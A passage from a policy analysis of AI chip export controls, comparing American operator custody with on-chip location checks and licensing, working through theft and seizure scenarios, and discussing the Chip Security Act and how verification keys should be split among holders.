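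If the operator discovers the owner after 30 days, the loss falls to 60,000 chip-days. A local operator may be better at discovering the owner than an American one, because it knows the local business families and can read the company registers. The result depends mostly on whether the operator wants to find out who the owner is.

More advanced chip-level safeguards might reveal something about a customer's work. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes mechanisms that would give an outside verifier direct evidence about the code and data on a chip. Officials could then learn that a supposed medical software company was training a language model, and ask why. They would still need ownership records to find the Chinese parent company.

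### Copied weights

Chip-days are a poor measure of the harm from stolen weights because the thief keeps a working copy. There is also much less time to stop the theft. A one-terabyte file takes about 13 minutes to send over a 10-gigabit connection, so an alarm the next morning would come too late.

Custody can limit this loss if the operator restricts fast connections and separates the people who hold the keys from those who can reach the machines. The chips can help by encrypting data. The H100 can encrypt its traffic with the rest of the server, but *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* notes that the direct links between chips would probably need encryption hardware too. A one-terabyte model has to use those links because it is spread over 13 H100s.

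### After a seizure

A host government that seizes the site and runs all 50,000 chips for three years gets about 55 million chip-days (50,000 × 1,095), enough for 470 DeepSeek runs. If 9 percent of the chips fail each year and nobody replaces them, the total is about 48 million.

American custody doesn't reduce either figure, because destroying the encryption keys from abroad protects only the data. Location checks don't reduce the figures either, because the seized chips are at the correct address and will reply on time until the host disconnects them.

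BIS's rules would still apply to the seized chips. Morrison Foerster explains that the November rule covers later changes in the chips' use, even if the new holder took no part in the original sale. A government that seized the site and rented a large part of it to a Chinese company would therefore appear to need a BIS license, though it presumably would not apply for one.

On-chip licensing limits the host to 750,000 chip-days (50,000 × 15) if expiry dates are evenly spread, because the average chip then has 15 days left on its license. That is 1.4 percent of the three-year total, but still enough for six DeepSeek runs. If all the licenses expired on the same day, the host could wait for a renewal and get twice as much.

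That figure also holds only if the chips have no unused licenses in storage. One spare 30-day license for each chip would add 1.5 million chip-days and triple the host's total. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* suggests that the regulator issue a new license only after receiving signed proof that the chip has used its old one. The operator can also erase the current licenses by switching off the power before it loses control.

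Daily licenses would leave the host with only 25,000 chip-days, but they may not be practical. One way to stop owners from reusing licenses is to record each one in memory that nobody can rewrite, and a chip may have only tens or hundreds of spare bits. At one bit per license, 100 bits would last eight years with 30-day licenses but little more than three months with daily ones. Asking the authority for fresh permission each time needs no such record, but the site would then depend on the authority answering every day.

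Some host governments might accept a weaker version, mentioned in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, in which licensing lets the authority monitor the chips but not stop them. That would be less threatening to an honest buyer, but after a seizure the host would again have 55 million chip-days.

### If the host defeats the lock

The result can change even if the lock fails on only a small share of the chips. If the host unlocks 700 of them, 1.4 percent of the site's total, those chips will supply another 750,000 chip-days over the rest of the three years.

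Licensing works much better if the host has to attack the chips one at a time. Suppose its laboratory needs six months to find a method and then unlocks ten chips a day. By the end of the third year, the host will have unlocked about 9,150 chips and gained 4.2 million chip-days from them, less than a tenth of what it would have had without licensing. If the laboratory instead finds a flaw that unlocks every chip after six months, the host gains about 46 million chip-days, and licensing does little more than delay it by those six months.

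Two papers give some support to the slower scenario. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* expects physical attacks to need expensive equipment and to be difficult to repeat reliably on thousands of chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) also describes a level of attacker for whom physical attacks are realistic but "selective rather than industrial". But it cites RAND's warning that existing security features don't protect a chip's operation from physical attack. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* calls the problems of hardware security "severe, unsolved". Intel already sells licenses that unlock features of its processors, but the locks mostly have to withstand customers trying to avoid paying, which is much easier than withstanding a state laboratory.

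A firmware flaw would be especially useful to a government that has seized the chips, because its engineers would have three years to find one mistake in software that nobody can update.

Better hardware would make these attacks harder. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* estimates that each of its security blocks would need fewer than 40,000 transistors, so ten thousand blocks would use at most 400 million, about half a percent of the 80 billion in an H100. That design is for future chips, but *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes a case for existing ones that encloses the chip and can destroy it if someone tampers. The case is meant for location checks but could presumably protect a license check too. Developing it would take perhaps one to two years, and producing and fitting it another year. Technicians would need physical access to every chip,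 so they would have to finish while the operator still controlled the site.

### Comparing the assumptions

Custody depends on the operator's honesty and its access to the site. An American operator can question a technician about missing parts, visit a customer's office and dismiss a manager, but it loses most of these powers when the host government evicts it. An on-chip license continues to limit use after an eviction, without cooperation from anyone at the site. However, the chip works for anyone with a valid license and stops working for anyone whose license isn't renewed, whether that is an army or a hospital.

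People and devices also tend to fail differently. A careless operator may miss one front company and catch the next, while a lock may work on every chip for years until someone finds a flaw, then fail on all of them within a week.

The probability of seizure affects which of these weaknesses is more serious. The site holds 100 times as many chips as the 500 the thieves took, so a 1 percent chance of seizure over three years has the same expected loss in chip-days as one certain theft of 500 chips that nobody recovers (0.01 × 54.75 million = 547,500). By the same measure, the front company's one-year rental of 2,000 chips is as serious as a 1.3 percent chance of seizure.

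In Singapore, even an estimate of 1 percent seems too high, so BIS should worry more about customers and inventories there. In a country that has just had a coup, the chance might be 20 percent, and the expected loss would be about 11 million chip-days, equivalent to that from 15 such front companies. Customer screening would not make up for that loss if anyone could run the chips.

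## Combining custody with on-chip checks

An American operator can investigate a suspicious customer, and a chip that needs a license to run can stop working for an army that has forced the operator out. The case for using both is obvious, but US rules have mostly treated American custody as a reason not to require on-chip checks.

### The ping-time question

In the January 2025 version of its VEU rules, BIS asked NVEU applicants how they could verify that their chips had not left the approved country. Its one example of acceptable evidence was "the ping times to nearby secure servers", which is a way to verify location by timing. UVEU applicants, which were American and allied companies, did not have to answer this question, but they had to accept on-site reviews by American officials, as NVEU applicants did.

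rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* treats this as the most concrete case of BIS making chip exports conditional on location checks. That is a little generous. Applicants had to submit only "an overview" of their ability to verify location, and one with a good inventory system could presumably have described that instead.

Nvidia made a similar distinction in November 2026, when it required its Fleet Intelligence software only for neoclouds outside the United States. Nvidia presents the tool as a way for customers to verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits. But the company has not given a start date, a list of covered chips or a penalty for refusing, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026).

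### The Chip Security Act

Congress first considered a stricter approach in Representative Bill Huizenga's *Chip Security Act* (2025), whose original text gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on every covered chip, regardless of who ran the data center. Huizenga, a Republican, introduced the bill in May 2025 with Bill Foster, and Senator Tom Cotton sponsors the Senate version, according to FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the bill.

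Later drafts gave companies other ways to comply. A July 2025 draft in the U.S. House of Representatives accepted on-site audits and "periodic certifications by a U.S.-headquartered entity, or its subsidiaries". Microsoft might have been able to comply by signing a statement about its own site in Johor. If so, American custody would itself have counted as the chip security mechanism.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed its version in March 2026. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes its main provisions:

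- Within a year of enactment, Commerce must require exported chips to have a mechanism that "enables reliable verification" of whether anyone has illegally diverted them.
- Within the same year, it must issue a rule requiring reports to BIS when a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has not been diverted. Companies get a reasonable time to check or repair the mechanism first.
- Within two years, it must assess stronger mechanisms. It may then require them, but has up to two more years to do so.
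- It may keep a registry of the location and user of every exported chip.

The mechanism can be physical, and the definition includes "periodic on-site audits or inventories". Rehman, who has no legal background, reads the bill as letting Commerce choose which kind of mechanism to require. If that is right, an American operator that admits auditors might comply without any on-chip checks. The word "inventories" is more worrying, because an operator can count its own chips, and a dishonest manager can report a false number. It would be up to Commerce to reject such counts on the ground that they aren't "reliable verification".

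Rehman also objects that "periodic" audits need not be random. This is a serious flaw, as the alleged dummy servers in the New York case suggest. There is still good reason to allow audits because, as the CAIS Action Fund points out, they suit air-gapped data centers, which have no connection to outside networks and so can't answer a distant server.

The March version's reporting rule is stronger than the one it replaced because it makes a failed check reportable. The earlier rule, an August 2025 amendment in the U.S. House of Representatives, would have required license holders to report "credible information" that a chip was in the wrong place, had reached the wrong user or had been tampered with. A manager could have avoided reporting by not looking for such information.

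The bill would not provide for on-chip licensing, so BIS would have to ask for it separately, or Congress would have to pass Foster's planned licensing bill.

In July 2026 the Senate's managers planned to add the act and two other chip bills to the annual defense bill, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), from Senator Banks's office. On December 3 Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, signaled support for the measures, according to Politico reporting relayed in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Scott's approval was the last one needed and that the text could appear within days.

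As of December 5, 2026, the act was not law. If the president signs it that month with the March deadlines intact, the basic requirement would be due by December 2027, and stronger mechanisms might not be compulsory until December 2030. Faisal describes the act as requiring "location tracking or inventory monitoring", which suggests that the negotiated text still allows a choice of mechanisms. The definition of "chip security mechanism" in the final text will determine whether an audited American site needs anything more.

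### A combined system

BIS and the operators could build most of the following system with existing chips. Only the last step needs new ones.

1. **Register the chips.** When a server leaves the factory, Nvidia and the server maker give BIS the chips' serial numbers, the certificates for their signing keys and the intended site. The act's optional registry would be a natural place for this list. If a chip hasn't responded from the site within, say, 60 days, someone asks the shipper where it is.
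2. **Match them on arrival.** Each chip signs a fresh challenge, and the operator records its building and rack.
3. **Time their replies.** The operator hosts landmark servers, since a large cloud company already has buildings and fast connections in many countries. An outside monitor seals the servers and controls their clocks. The landmarks also time one another. Otherwise thieves could move a landmark to Shenzhen along with the chips.
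4. **Send alarms elsewhere.** A failed check goes to the monitor and the operator at the same moment. The monitor passes unexplained failures to BIS.
5. **Inspect when the records disagree.** Inspectors also open a few random servers, in case someone has learned to forge replies.
6. **Renew on-chip licenses only while the operator has control.** The operator's staff outside the host country confirm each week that they still run the site. If they report a seizure, or stop confirming, renewals stop.

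The inventory and the timing make up for each other's weaknesses. Voltgrid News reports an estimate by Georgetown's CSET that timing is accurate to about 20 miles at best. At that accuracy, it can't reliably distinguish a site in Johor Bahru from one across the strait in Singapore, let alone from a nearby building owned by the same landlord. The inventory gives the exact rack, but it is reliable only if the person who wrote it was honest.

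Comparing the records can also tell inspectors what kind of problem to look for.

| Shipment list | Operator's inventory | Chip's reply | Possible explanation | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shipped | Never arrived | None | Theft in transit | Question the carrier |
| Shipped | In its rack | None | Fault, network failure or false inventory | Ask to see the chip |
| Shipped | Destroyed | Valid | Theft from disposal, or a clerical error | Inspect the site and the disposal firm |
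| Not listed | In its rack | Valid | Gray-market purchase or registry error | Ask for the invoice |

A list of silent servers would save inspectors a lot of time. An inspector choosing at random would need about 47 hours to be fairly sure of finding at least one of 20 emptied servers among 2,000. With the list, the same inspector could open all 20 in three hours and 20 minutes, plus time for any others that are silent for innocent reasons.

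An outside monitor could also notice a technician who exaggerates faults. If the 50,000-chip site normally loses about 48 chips a week to independent faults, the weekly count usually varies by about seven either way. If a technician doubled the count, the monitor could ask questions after one week instead of six months. But a thief who took five chips a week would stay within the ordinary variation, so someone also has to examine the broken chips.

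### Who should hold each key

The system depends on several secret keys. If one organization held them all, it could forge the records meant to expose it.

| Key | Holder | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Each chip's signing key | The chip alone | Anyone with a copy can answer for the chip from another country |
| Keys that certify chips and firmware | Nvidia, with two people approving each use | Nvidia knows which chips and firmware are genuine |
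| Landmark keys | The outside monitor | The operator might want to report false times |
| License keys | One each for BIS, the operator's US headquarters and an escrow company | No holder can renew or stop licenses alone |
| Keys to customers' data | The customer or operator, outside the host country | A host that seizes the site can't read the data |

Each license would need signatures from any two of its three key holders: the operator, BIS and the escrow company. A dishonest operator could not renew the licenses of chips it had sold to smugglers unless BIS or the escrow company also signed. If BIS's server failed, or one official refused to sign without cause, the operator and the escrow company could keep the site running. If the operator went bankrupt, BIS and the escrow company could keep it running. After a seizure, the host would have none of the keys, and all three holders would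 refuse to sign.

Splitting the license keys would restrain a rogue official or a corrupt manager, but it would do little to reassure a host government that fears Washington. The US government could lawfully order an American operator not to sign, and BIS would then withhold its signature too. Moving the escrow company to Switzerland wouldn't help, because the company's signature alone isn't enough.

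### Shared points of failure

Two safeguards are much better than one only if they fail for different reasons. Suppose the operator's controls miss 10 percent of thefts and the location checks miss 5 percent. If the misses are unrelated, 0.5 percent of thefts go undetected. But if one administrator can both alter the inventory records and silence the location alarms, and helps with 4 percent of thefts, at least 4 percent go undetected, eight times as many.

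Fleet Intelligence, for example, relies heavily on Nvidia. According to Nvidia, a program on the operator's machine collects measurements, which the chip signs under certificates that trace back to Nvidia. An Nvidia service compares the measurements with Nvidia's reference values, daily or on demand, and the customer sees the result on an Nvidia dashboard.

Nvidia designed Fleet Intelligence to find faulty chips, and it is a sensible way to do that. As an export safeguard, though, it relies on Nvidia to check its own products for its own customers, and Nvidia loses sales if it finds too much. The alerts also go to the company that might be hiding something. Nvidia has not said whether BIS will get the data outside audits. Nvidia has published the source code of the program on the operator's machine, so BIS could pay an independent monitor to run a separate checking service and receive the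 alerts. Fleet Intelligence attests only Blackwell and the newer Vera Rubin chips, so H100s would need other software.

An operator that hosts the landmarks creates a similar problem even if it can't touch their clocks, because it can still control their network connections. One remedy is for competitors such as Amazon and Microsoft to host the landmarks that time each other's chips, since neither company has much reason to cover up for the other.

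A flaw shared by every chip is harder to guard against. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* argues that built-in location checks would give attackers a new way into the systems that use the chips. This objection is strongest against on-chip licensing, because an attacker who took over the license system could stop every chip at once. It is weaker against Nvidia's monitoring program, which Nvidia says only reads data and can't change a server's settings. It hardly applies to audits, which need no new software.

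Custody lets the operator physically check that the chips are still in their racks, even if every signature from the on-chip checks is forged. The operator therefore has reason to keep opening random servers even after years of perfect replies from the chips. The operator learns little from either safeguard once the host government has cut the data center's network cables.

### Cost, outages and customer secrecy

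Monitoring is cheap. Even at Avellar and Grunewald's upper estimate, a landmark network that covers a million chips would cost $12.50 a year per chip, about the price of renting one for five hours. Before Fleet Intelligence's general release, the American neocloud Lambda used it to find failing chips. A company like that could share the location results with a monitor at very little extra cost.

Delay may matter more to buyers than the price of the checks. Martin quotes Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at an American server company with a hub in Malaysia, who calls the new US rules "another hurdle" for customers who have already passed screening. He would adopt Fleet Intelligence if it helped those customers get approval. In the Senate version of the act, Congress would find that chip checks could allow "streamlined and larger shipments" to partner countries. BIS could already decide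 license applications faster for sites that accept the checks. Honest owners would benefit because location checks let them provide evidence that nobody has diverted their chips, as *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* notes.

False alarms become expensive with licensing, because stopping a site with 50,000 chips for a day costs $3 million in rent. A failed location check should therefore prompt an inquiry and never stop a chip by itself. License renewals should stop only if the operator reports a loss of control or is out of contact for longer than any ordinary cable repair takes.

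Customers may also worry about what the checks reveal. A location reply needs only an identity, a time and a signature. Fleet Intelligence collects much more, including how heavily each chip is working, which a competitor could use to guess when a company was training a new model. *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that Nvidia also now asks neoclouds for customer lists and each customer's capacity needs before it allocates chips. Nvidia runs its own cloud service, so some operators would be giving this information to a competitor.

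The outside monitor doesn't need customers' names or usage figures, which the operator can keep and show to BIS in an investigation. If BIS needed to know what a customer was computing, it could use a method CNAS has proposed that lets users prove specific claims, such as the amount of computation in a training run, without exposing sensitive data. But this method would require secure hardware in the chip, which a location check doesn't need.

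### Using fewer checks at safer sites

BIS could require only part of the system at some sites. Registration and matching on arrival are cheap enough to use for every exported chip, and they cover the time in transit, when the operator doesn't yet have the chips. Regular location checks are most useful where a foreign landlord controls physical access or an outside firm handles repairs. Requiring them only at those sites would still be a substantial burden in Southeast Asia, where most data center capacity is colocation.

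On-chip licensing makes sense only where seizure is a real possibility. If a host government seized the 50,000-chip site, 30-day licenses would deny it about 54 million chip-days over three years. If false alarms stopped the whole site for one day a year, honest customers would lose 150,000 chip-days over the same period. Assuming a chip-day gained by the host does as much harm as one lost by a customer, licensing is worthwhile when the chance of seizure over three years exceeds about 0.3 percent. I would put Singapore below that threshold and a country with a recent coup far above it. Licensing would also reduce trust in American suppliers, which the calculation leaves out and which is a reason to set the threshold higher.

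### The operators' objection

Large cloud companies can reasonably say that on-chip checks duplicate what they already do. They track every server because servers are expensive, and they have little reason to tolerate smuggling. Smuggling also tends to happen elsewhere. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports that investigations have found it typically occurs in transit, on established trade routes. Extra software on every server would also need to be secured, and the engineers who maintain it could be looking for intruders instead.

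American cloud operators are right about licensing at low-risk sites, and probably right that daily location checks would rarely find a problem in a building they own and guard. But theft in transit is a reason to register chips before they leave the factory. It is also hard to know how few chips the operators lose, because nobody outside the companies regularly counts them. Letting an outsider compare an operator's records with signed replies from the chips takes little effort if the records are accurate, and if they are wrong, both the operator and BIS should want to know.
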